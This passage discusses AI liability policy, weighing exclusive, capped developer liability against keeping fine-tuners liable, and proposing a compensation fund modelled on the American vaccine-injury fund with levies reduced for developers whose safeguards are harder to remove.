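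Holding the upstream developer liable frees the fine-tuner from liability only if the developer's liability replaces the fine-tuner's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making developers' liability strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A cap makes such a risk easier to insure, and exclusive liability makes it clear whom victims should sue. But exclusive liability also shields other parties from being sued, so they may take too little care, and it would be a poor rule for deliberate misuse. If fine-tuners remained liable, a developer that had paid the victims could sue them to recover the money. The developer would then have a strong reason to look for the fine-tuners, though they probably couldn't repay much.

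A compensation fund would let victims be paid before anyone chooses a defendant. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the American fund for vaccine injuries, where about 60% of awards come from settlements that don't determine whether a vaccine caused the injury. If every AI developer paid the same levy into a similar fund, none would save money by being careful, so the levy would have to be lower for developers whose safeguards proved harder to remove. The fund would not deter fine-tuners, and the government would still have to find them.
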